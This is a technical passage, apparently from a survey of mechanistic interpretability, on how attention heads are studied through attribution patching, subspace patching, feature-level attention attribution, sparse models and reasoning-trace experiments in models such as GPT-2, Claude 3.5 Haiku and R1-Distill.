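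The drawback is the number of routes to test. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one is in a later layer than the other. Testing queries, keys and values separately makes 28,512 routes, and each needs new runs for every pair of sentences. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a method that reduces this work by starting at the output, finding which incoming connections matter, and then examining only the components at the other end of those connections.

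### Estimating patches from gradients

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. If $a$ is a component's activation and $L$ is the score, the estimated effect of patching is

$$(a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{target}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken in the target run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every component's effect for a pair of prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch.

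The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line, which is badly wrong when the softmax is saturated. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and the first one's attention score is 6 higher, so its weight is 0.9975. In the source run, the first position's attention score is 6 lower than the second's. Patching the key or query that causes this difference would reduce the weight to 0.0025, a drop of 0.995. But the softmax is nearly flat at 0.9975, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the estimated drop is only 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03. Attribution patching would therefore miss the query or key that determines where a sharply focused head attends, and these heads look the most convincing in an attention plot.

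Kramár and colleagues fix this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what follows. For a query, the corrected estimate is

$$\sum_j \left(\alpha_j^{\text{patched}} - \alpha_j\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_j}$$

This amounts to a pattern-only patch with an approximate last step. The value vectors stay fixed and affect the estimate through the gradient. For the head's direct effect on the logit difference, the gradient for position $j$ is $v_j W_O \cdot u$, with the final normalisation treated as a constant. In a test on Pythia-12B, many of the attention components that the plain method missed were queries and keys, and this correction recovered most of them. It takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

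A second kind of error occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects almost cancel. If the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, the total is 0.2. If the method overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives a total of 0.02, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the estimate with the gradient through one layer removed at a time. They still recommend running real patches on the highest-ranked components, because the estimates are only for deciding what to test first.

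Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, used attribution patching on the connections between components. They fine-tuned four models for sentiment classification, translation and question answering, and measured how much each layer's attention patterns changed. The layers whose attention changed most were generally not the ones with the most important components. The team confirmed with real patches that the selected connections mattered much more than random ones. But the study used the plain linear formula, so it could have missed connections that work by changing saturated attention weights, which would make attention look less important than it is.

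### How the set-up changes the result

Zhang and Nanda tried to rediscover the Mary and John circuit by patching one head at a time from a clean run into a corrupted one. They corrupted the second "John" in two ways, by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding random noise to its token vector, and measured the effect both as a probability and as a logit difference. They counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's. These are the numbers they found in three of the classes:

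| Corruption and measure | Name movers | S-inhibition heads | Negative name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other name, probability | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise, probability | 0 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Other name, logit difference | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

No version of patching found all three name movers when Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", but almost every version did when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead. Name movers copy values from those earlier names, and changing only the second "John" doesn't alter those values.

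Noise seems to disrupt the model as well as remove information. Name movers normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they attend almost equally to both names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads gave a restoration score of only 0.49, compared with 1.04 with an ordinary corrupted sentence. Noise also made duplicate-token head 0.10 look harmful, although that head helps on clean sentences. These distortions are a good reason to prefer natural sentences where possible.

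Probability has a different weakness. Unlike a logit difference, it cannot fall below zero. In the corrupted run with the other name, the probability of the original answer is only 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than that. Patching negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which just missed the threshold.

The measure can also change which position looks important. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at each token of a landmark's name, using questions such as where the Eiffel Tower is. The last token of the name had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when the results differ.

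### Patching part of an activation

A single head or layer can carry several kinds of information at once. Researchers therefore sometimes patch only one direction of an activation. With a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$a_{\text{target}} + \big((a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{target}})\cdot v\big)\,v$$

A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) finds $v$ by training, usually by rewarding directions that change the model's answer in the desired way.

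Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that patching along a direction can produce an illusion. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The first number has no effect on the output. The second would affect it, but is always 0 without patching. Suppose we patch from a source input of 5 into a target input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the output for the source input. The patch produces this result without changing the third number, which normally carries the signal. It works because the difference between the inputs in the first number changes the second number, which affects the output.

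To look for this in GPT-2 small, they tried to transfer the information about which of the two names comes first. The source and target sentences had the names in the opposite order but the same right answer, so transferring only the position should make the model choose the wrong name. The restoration score would not work here, because the source and target logit differences are nearly the same. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how much of the original logit difference the patch removed, with anything above 100% meaning that the model now tended to prefer the wrong name. They also counted how often the wrong name became the model's prediction:

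| Patch at the final position, layer 8 | Logit difference removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP layer's hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

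The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. It can't affect the answer by itself, but removing it eliminated most of the patch's effect. A similar removal in the residual stream made little difference.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that the third number in the toy network, which actually carries the signal, fails the same test. If one removes the part of its direction that the output weights ignore, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. They also consider changing 4.2% of predictions a failure to find anything, and object that another experiment by Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Makelov and colleagues had argued that 46.7% is large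 for one component, since a few such components together could change the prediction.

The reply shows that the disconnected-part test can't identify an illusion on its own. The first two rows of the table are still hard to reconcile with the model using the learned MLP direction for this purpose, because replacing the whole activation, which contains that direction, didn't help at all. Both teams agree that the residual stream after layer 8 carries the position information and that the MLP layer contributes little.

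Wu and colleagues also found that a direction learned across all the heads of layer 8 switched the model's answer in many cases, but a direction learned in any one head never did. Together, heads 8.6 and 8.10, both S-inhibition heads, switched it in less than 20% of cases. In layer 9, up to 11 heads were needed to match the whole layer's result for the right name, and 9.9, the strongest name mover, scored 0% by itself. These figures count only switched answers, so a head could change the logits a lot and still score 0%.

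### Learned directions and benchmarks

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how patching part of an activation can have more effect than patching all of it. If one splits an activation into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. The sum is exact in the toy network because the network is linear. There, patching the suspicious direction adds 4 to the output, patching the direction at right angles to it among the first two numbers subtracts 4, and patching the third number adds 4, which gives the same total of 4 as patching the whole activation. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only when the rest changes the output in the opposite direction, and training that rewards large effects will tend to select such parts.

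Patching a learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places compared. In one film review, patching the whole state at the verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of switching the whole input, while patching the learned direction had 86%. Using the same method to learn directions that match the whole-state patch's effect, instead of directions with the largest possible effect, removed most of the excess.

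Much of the excess came from attention, since freezing later attention patterns removed 58% of the excess but only about 10% of the whole-state patches' effect. A learned direction can apparently make later heads attend to a position that they would ignore if the model received the complete source activation. This is a serious problem for using learned directions to find out why a head attends where it does.

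It also affects benchmarks that rank methods for locating information in a model. On CausalGym, which has 29 grammar-related tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the source and target positions, which matters in 19 of the tasks, but DAS still scored higher after they corrected this. They conclude that its higher scores come from the training objective and don't show that it locates information better.

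Two other benchmarks, RAVEL and *MIB*, mostly count how often a patch produces the intended answer. An excess is harder to see there, because once the whole-state patch gets every example right, no method can score higher. Two methods could then tie even if one relied on effects the model does not normally produce. For the Mary and John task, *MIB* instead uses the squared distance between logits. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest always reporting the effect of the whole-state patch next to that of a learned direction.

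### Moving a head's state to another prompt

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler circuit preserves it, and the result carries over to new examples. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) also examined whether the activation of a head that passes the usual tests can carry a computation into another prompt.

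The study used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. Each kind of task included opposite operations, such as adding hours to a time and subtracting them. Quirke asked four things about the selected heads:

- Does zeroing the head damage this kind of task more than others?
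- Can a simple classifier read the task from the head's activation?
- After zeroing the head, does putting back its own activation repair the damage?
- Does moving its activation into a prompt that asks for the opposite operation make the model carry out the source prompt's operation?

Qwen's time problems looked promising because zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which cuts its probability by about 85%. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486. The leading head was L0H0, the first head in the first layer. After zeroing it, restoring its activation over the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at answer positions repaired only 6%, so L0H0 matters mainly while the model reads the question.

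Quirke then copied L0H0's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer more than three times as likely. In a control where the source and target prompts used the same operation, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose even more, by 1.338. Other candidate answers and distractors also became more likely. The patch was therefore carrying general information about the source prompt, rather than the instruction to add that the first result alone would suggest.

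This is less surprising because L0H0 is in the first layer, where heads read token vectors before any other component has changed them. Copying its output across the whole prompt therefore mostly inserts information about the source prompt's words. Deeper heads are a better test of the idea, and they failed too. In Llama, restoring head L8H11 repaired 95% of the damage on comparisons, but moving its activation made the source answer less likely, by 0.21. In Mistral, restoring L25H12 repaired all the damage on dates, but moving its activation changed the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001.

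The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Each kind of task had 25 items, and the results for individual heads lack complete confidence intervals. The method also might not have detected a transferable computation even if one existed. In Qwen, adding a known task direction raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly gave the opposite instruction. In a small model trained for the purpose, adding the direction did override the instruction, raising the rate from 0.04 to 0.94, but only in one of three training runs. So Quirke doesn't claim that these models lack transferable states. The results do show that a head can pass the first three tests and fail the fourth, and that without the control, the 1.209 would have looked like a success.

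### Heads chosen on symbols and tested on sentences

A more modest kind of transfer reuses only the choice of heads, not their activations. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for heads that respond to the balance of evidence in Pythia-410M. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, some B and some C, followed by 50 copies of A. One prompt might have 50 Bs and 150 Cs, and its partner the reverse. The model then had to choose between two words, such as "various" and "successful". Neither was correct, but the logit difference between them changed with the counts by an amount $\Delta$.

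To select heads, they combined ablation with patching in both directions. If $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$ is the change that remains after zeroing a set of heads, and $\Gamma$ is the change that patching in the heads' average outputs from the opposite count produces, the two scores are

$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

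With $\Delta = 2$, an ablation that leaves 0.3 has a removal score of 0.85. A patch that produces 1.4 has a recovery score of 0.7, and so does one that produces 2.6, because overshooting counts as an error. A patch therefore doesn't score well just for having a large effect.

When all the Bs came first, a single head was enough for a removal score of 0.906 and a recovery score of 0.974. When all the Cs came first, 12 heads reached a removal score of only 0.655 and a recovery score of 0.759. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer scored below 0.1 in every ordering. But heads chosen for one ordering did not always work for another. With eight heads in each set, recovery scores across orderings ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, so "heads that count evidence" would be too general a label.

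The test on ordinary language used sixteen short reports about two possible states. The model had to answer yes or no when asked whether one state had more support than the other. Counting words isn't enough, because "the item is open" and "the item is not closed" both support "open". The researchers had chosen eight heads using only symbolic prompts with yes-or-no answers. Removing those heads lowered accuracy on the ordinary-language test by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets from the same layers.

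This is good evidence that the eight heads matter for both kinds of prompt, at least in this one small model. That is a weaker claim than the one Quirke tested, because the heads could do different things for each kind. Both kinds of prompt also used the same answer words, so some of the heads may affect the choice between "yes" and "no" rather than help weigh the reports.

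## Explaining attention with features instead of whole heads

Ablation and patching experiments usually remove or replace whole heads. But a head can have several functions and can share a function with other heads, so it may be the wrong unit for explaining an answer. Some researchers now explain attention with features, which are smaller pieces of what a model represents.

### One head, several jobs

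Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, worked out what heads could do from their weights, without running the model. For each head they calculated

$$M = E\,W_V W_O\,W_U$$

where the rows of $E$ are the model's token vectors. The entry of $M$ for "France" and "Paris" shows how strongly the head promotes "Paris" when it attends to "France". They collected word pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital and verb to past tense. A head counted as implementing a relation if, for at least 15% of the pairs, the second word was among the tokens that the head promoted most for the first.

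By this test, each of the three name movers and two negative name movers in GPT-2 small implements many relations besides copying or suppressing names. The relations fell into four categories: algorithms, knowledge, language and translation. In the larger GPT-2 XL, 38% of the heads that implemented any relation covered more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. The 15% threshold is lenient, so a head may implement some of these additional relations only weakly.

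The labels do reflect something models use. In Pythia 12B, zeroing the 75 heads with the highest country-to-capital scores lowered accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0% but hardly changed accuracy on two control tasks. Zeroing 75 random heads lowered accuracy on capitals only to 95%.

What a head does can depend on the text. Based on its weights, head 8.11 in GPT-2 small should copy 88% of names if it attends only to the name. It copied 23% of names after "This is a document about", but 92% when the prompt began with examples of copying ("John->John; Donna->Donna"). The weights were the same in both cases, but the head apparently attended to the name much more in the second.

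### One job, several heads

A layer can also spread one job over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team described a toy version on the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team invented five jobs, each with its own attention pattern and information to copy, and trained a layer with only two heads to do all five. The trained heads combined the jobs much as small networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.

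*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) approximates each attention layer in Pythia-160M with thousands of much simpler units and traces each unit back to the original heads. About half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. One unit, which predicts "you" when a phrase repeats, was split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7.

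The exact share of units spread over several heads is uncertain. It is half in the paper's appendix, the source of the figures here, but about 25% in the main text. The units also belong to an approximation, and a different approximation might divide the work differently.

Both problems make attention plots harder to interpret. A head has only one set of attention weights at each position, and all its jobs share it. A high weight on "Mary" could come from a job unrelated to the answer, and the job that does matter may be partly done by other heads.

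### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to something recognisable in the text, such as the name of an aunt or uncle. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, plus a constant and leftover error.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used sparse autoencoders to explain why heads in Anthropic's models attend where they do. Let $x_q$ be the residual stream at the position that attends and $x_k$ the residual stream at the position that receives attention. Before the softmax, the head's score is

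$$s = x_q\,B\,x_k^\top, \qquad B = \frac{W_Q W_K^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This is a bilinear function, meaning that it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other stays fixed. If one of the vectors is a sum, the score is therefore a sum too. The autoencoder rewrites both vectors as sums:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j c_j v_j + b + e_k$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $a_i$ and $c_j$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions, $b$ is the constant, and $e_q$ and $e_k$ are the errors. Multiplying out gives

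$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i c_j\,(v_i B v_j^\top) + \sum_i a_i\,v_i B (b+e_k)^\top + \sum_j c_j\,(b+e_q) B v_j^\top + (b+e_q) B (b+e_k)^\top$$

The first sum has one term for each pair of features, with one feature from each position. If the features have strengths of 3 and 2, and $v_i B v_j^\top$ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. The other terms involve the constant or the errors. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions and list them by size. With 50 active features at each position, there are 2,500 pairs, but a few may account for much of the score.

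The formula leaves out two steps. Many models normalise the residual stream before computing queries and keys, which researchers can handle with a linear approximation. Many also rotate queries and keys according to position, so the score depends partly on where the tokens are.

### How much each head carried

QK attributions explain a head's attention score, but not what the head's attention contributes to the answer. Kamath and colleagues use attribution graphs to explain that contribution. The nodes in these graphs are features, and each connection shows how much one feature contributed to a later one.

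Anthropic's earlier graphs treated attention patterns as fixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence with the name "Sally", the graph showed a strong connection from "Sally" features at an earlier occurrence of the name to the "Sally" logit. In effect, the graph showed that the model answered "Sally" because it had attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it had attended there.

The new graphs also divide each connection among the heads that carried it. Suppose a source feature has direction $v_s$ and strength $a_s$, and a target feature in the next layer has direction $v_t$ and strength $a_t$. Head $h$'s share of the connection, called its head loading, is

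$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_s W_V^h W_O^h\,v_t^\top\big)\,\alpha_h$$

where $\alpha_h$ is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The term in brackets measures how well the head's value-output part turns the source feature into the target feature. A head with a low attention weight can therefore have a larger loading than one with a high weight.

This formula works only if a connection crosses a single layer. With 12 heads per layer, information can cross a layer through any of the heads or stay in the residual stream, which makes 13 routes even without the MLP layers. Over ten layers, the number of routes grows to about 138 billion ($13^{10}$). Kamath and colleagues avoid this by finding features in the residual stream at every layer, so each connection crosses only one layer and has one loading per head.

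They also tried finding features in the output of each attention layer, and replacing attention layers with a simpler substitute. Both left larger errors than the method they chose, because inaccuracies built up from layer to layer. But with the chosen method, connections through MLP layers are no longer linear, so an explanation of one prompt may not apply to others.

### Aunt Sally

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found the same two stages as with the previous-token and induction heads in GPT-2 small:

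1. At the first "Sally", some heads attend back to "Aunt". The main reason is an interaction between "first name" features at "Sally" and features for a title before a name, which respond to words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". The heads carry over the information that the previous word was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally". One interaction raises the score of any name, and another raises the score of names of aunts and uncles in particular. The heads carry over "Sally" features, which become features for saying "Sally".

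To test the second stage, the researchers selected the heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the second "Aunt", roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. In these heads, they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features of "Sally" when computing the keys and left the values unchanged. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

This intervention gives stronger evidence than an ordinary ablation of the same heads. The heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it, so the intervention shows that the answer depended on why they attended there. It also shows that the interaction favouring any name was not enough by itself.

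When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect self-repair, in which later heads start to attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. The 3 to 10% may therefore include many heads that matter only because they can compensate for others.

Several pairs of features can each add to the same attention score. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". "Mary" features at the last position match features on "Sue" that mark it as the word after "Mary". Features for the names of aunts and uncles, present at both positions, also match each other. Mixed pairs, such as a "Mary" feature with a feature for an aunt's name, contribute little. An attention plot would show a single weight on "Sue" that combines both matches.

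### Multiple choice and bananas

In another example, the model was asked whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The heads that led it to answer "B" attended to that option's tokens because "correct answer" features were active there. These heads tended to attend to correct answers in any text, and more strongly when the text called for a multiple-choice answer. When Kamath and colleagues turned these features down at option B and up at A or C, again only in the keys, the model's answer shifted, which confirmed the mechanism.

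The model says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries moved attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from yes to no. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

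The attention weights of these heads are very informative, because whether a head attends to "banana" is the result of the check. But the plot alone isn't enough to tell which group a head belongs to. Many of these heads also seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, and Kamath and colleagues warn that their labels describe only how the heads behave on the prompts they studied.

### Competition and missing information

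A large term in a score doesn't always explain where a head attends, because the softmax depends on differences between scores. Suppose one pair of features adds 4 to the score of "Mary" and another pair adds 4 to the score of every other position. The first term would top the list of terms for "Mary", but together the two pairs wouldn't change the attention weights. A term that lowers the score of "John" by 3 might determine where the head attends, but it wouldn't appear in the list for "Mary".

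*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes the same point about scores between features. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, including negative terms, but they must search them by hand for important inhibition.

The autoencoders' errors also limit this method. In the multiple-choice example, the graph suggested that the "correct answer" features came from combining features for 1945 and the end of World War II. It couldn't show how they were combined, because too much of the input from other tokens was in the error terms. Even when the features are clear, many heads may carry a connection. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, argue that head loadings usually don't lead to simple attention circuits, because of superposition across heads.

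In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) split $W_Q W_K^\top$ into separate pairs of directions rather than training autoencoders. They calculate how much each earlier component writes along each direction and rank these signals by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax. They then remove the signals one at a time, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a threshold. Because positions compete for attention in the softmax, each removal changes the whole row of weights, and a signal counts only if it raises one position's score relative to the others.

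On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, this reduced the average circuit for one prompt to 85 components, from 205 with an earlier version of the method. The circuits depended strongly on which name came first, so "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" can lead to the same answer through different signals. Another language model wrote a short description of each signal, and 63% of the descriptions for GPT-2 small passed a statistical test, compared with 31% for Gemma-2 2B. A vague description could still pass, because it only had to fit the texts where the signal was strongest more closely than it fit random texts. The removal procedure targets the attention weight rather than the answer, although removing some of the signals often affected the answer too.

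### Replacing attention layers

He, Wang and colleagues address superposition by training a substitute, called Lorsa, for each attention layer. Lorsa has far more heads than the original layer, but each head copies only one number and writes it in one direction. Only the most active heads at each position contribute to the output.

The substitute can split one task into simple parts. For "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three Lorsa heads carry information about 36, the only number that all three respond to. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8.

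These are the sizes per layer:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Original parameters | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Lorsa parameters | 18 million | 512 million |

In one set of tests, even this larger layer left about 11% of the variance in the original output unexplained, and most of the Lorsa heads were inactive. The heads were about as easy to interpret as features from sparse autoencoders. But they don't fully separate the reasons for attending, because heads share queries and keys in groups of 64 in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. Giving each head its own smaller set made the approximation much worse.

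Researchers have since combined Lorsa with substitutes for MLP layers. The interpretability site Neuronpedia can produce the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

### Training models to attend less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model instead. They gave every pair of positions in every head a gate that is either open or closed, then continued training with a penalty on open gates. The penalty grew while the model's prediction loss stayed below a set limit. Closing a gate removes an attention weight without increasing the others, so it is possible for a head to attend to no positions at all.

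These are their results for GPT-2 small:

| | Ordinary model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 3.48 | about 3.50 |
| Attention connections in use | all | 0.22% |
| Heads that explain 90% of a copying task | 61 | 9 |
| Heads that carry 80% of the link from "large" to "small" in "The opposite of 'large' is" | more than 40 | 5 |

The increase in loss means the model gives the right next token about 2% less probability on average. In OLMo-7B, a larger open model, 0.44% of connections remained and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across ten attribution graphs for GPT-2, 90% of a typical connection ran through 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions in the sparse model. Calculating these contributions took minutes per graph instead of hours.

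However, the explanations apply to the sparse model, and the original GPT-2 may reach its answers in another way. Draye and colleagues trained the sparse model to imitate the original's predictions, but the 2019 experiments on attention showed that models can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights. The feature-level results also come only from GPT-2, because training the necessary features for OLMo-7B would have taken too much compute.

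Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, made the weights sparse instead of the attention patterns. Their sparsest models, trained from scratch on Python code, have about one nonzero weight in 1,000. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

One circuit determines whether the model closes quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. At the opening mark, an early MLP layer separately records that the token is a quotation mark and which kind it is. A later head uses the first record as its key and the second as its value. The information that determines the answer is therefore in the value, and the head's attention plot should look much the same for both kinds of mark.

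Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the leading models. The researchers have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned mappings between the two. When they changed the type of quotation mark recorded in a sparse model and mapped that change onto the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark.

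## Attention heads in long written reasoning

GPT-2 small completes the Mary and John sentence in one pass through its layers. Many newer models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, often using thousands of tokens. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace.

The model generates each token of the trace in a separate pass, in which it computes logits, samples a token from the resulting probabilities and adds it to the text. For an average response of 4,208 tokens, the 1,920 heads of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B compute about 8.1 million rows of attention weights, one for each head at each token. A plot of one head's weights at the final token shows one of those rows.

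Earlier passes affect later ones in two ways. The model stores the keys and values from each position, and heads in later passes can attend to them. The chosen tokens also become part of the input. These tokens are the only way for a result from the last layer to get back to the first, because information within the network moves only from earlier layers to later ones. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) puts it, long serial chains of cognition have to pass through the chain of thought.

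Suppose a reasoning trace ends with "So the answer is 19". A head at that point may put nearly all its weight on an earlier "19" and copy it. The attention plot would correctly show the copying, but explaining why the model reached 19 would require examining the forward passes that first produced the number, perhaps a hundred sentences earlier.

*Look at Where You Think* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3.5-4B, a model that reasons about images. Some of its heads attend to the part of the image that contains the evidence while the model is writing sentences that state visual facts, rather than when it gives its answer. Their focus on the evidence weakens by about a quarter over the course of the trace. These heads still matter for answers. When the model had to choose an answer without reasoning, removing eight of them lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 36.8%, while removing random heads from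 the same layers changed nothing. Plotting their weights only at the final answer would miss most of what they do.

### Errors that the model corrects later

In a longer trace, removing a head can cause more mistakes, but the model also has more chances to correct them. Suppose removing a head adds a 1% risk of a mistake to each of 144 sentences. If any mistake ruined the answer, the model would fail 76% of the time. If it corrected nine out of ten mistakes, it would fail only 13% of the time. A small drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the head did little, or that later sentences repaired the damage. Unlike self-repair within one pass, this repair can take place in the written text.

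In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested how often a model corrects mistakes in its reasoning. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in steps, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". Then they changed a digit in one step, for example turning the second "511" into "611". If the next result depended on that number, the model would have written "641". Across five kinds of step, it gave the result that fitted the altered number only 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and gave the original one otherwise.

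When the model could continue freely after the change, it usually dealt with the error. The researchers read 60 of these continuations:

| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Gave the right answer without acknowledging that it had ignored the faulty steps | 13.3% |
| Added an unnecessary step that made the error fit the right answer | 10.0% |
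| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |

Another language model sorted all 3,072 continuations and put 66.6% in the first group and 11.7% in the last. Three-digit addition is easy enough that GPT-OSS-20B may compute the sum without writing any steps, so these rates could be much lower on hard problems. Kang and colleagues also warn that even an explicit correction might only justify an answer the model had already computed.

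In their last experiment, they tested their suspicion that the model shifts its attention away from a faulty number. They forced it to use attention patterns recorded on 20 other sums without errors, and it then relied more on the faulty number, as they had predicted. This suggests that disturbing a run can itself change the attention weights, which makes it harder to use such a run to find out what the weights normally do.

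Inserting a single error into a reasoning trace is a milder test than ablating a head throughout it, because an intact model can then correct the error. When researchers ablate a head throughout the trace, the forward passes that could correct a mistake also run without that head.

### Which sentences matter

A reasoning trace has too many tokens, and the model too many heads, to examine every combination, so "Thought Anchors", a 2025 study by Bogdan and colleagues, analyses traces sentence by sentence. They chose ten difficult maths problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. A language model sorted the sentences into eight types, including calculations (33%), recalled facts (20%), plans (16%) and expressions of uncertainty (14%), such as "Wait, is that always the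 case?".

One way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model before and after it and compare the answers the model gives. Calculations matter most by this measure, but it doesn't capture a sentence's effect on later reasoning. For example, an early sentence may lead the model to do a decisive calculation 50 sentences later.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish. They generated 100 continuations that keep sentence $S$ and 100 in which the model writes a new sentence $T$ in its place. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original, and compared the final answers:

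$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \text{ replaces } S)\,\big\|\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

If a problem had only two possible answers, and the model answered correctly in 80% of continuations with the sentence and 30% without it, the sentence's importance would be 0.58.

Plans and expressions of uncertainty scored higher than calculations and recalled facts, including in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Many calculations seem to follow almost automatically once the model has selected what to calculate.

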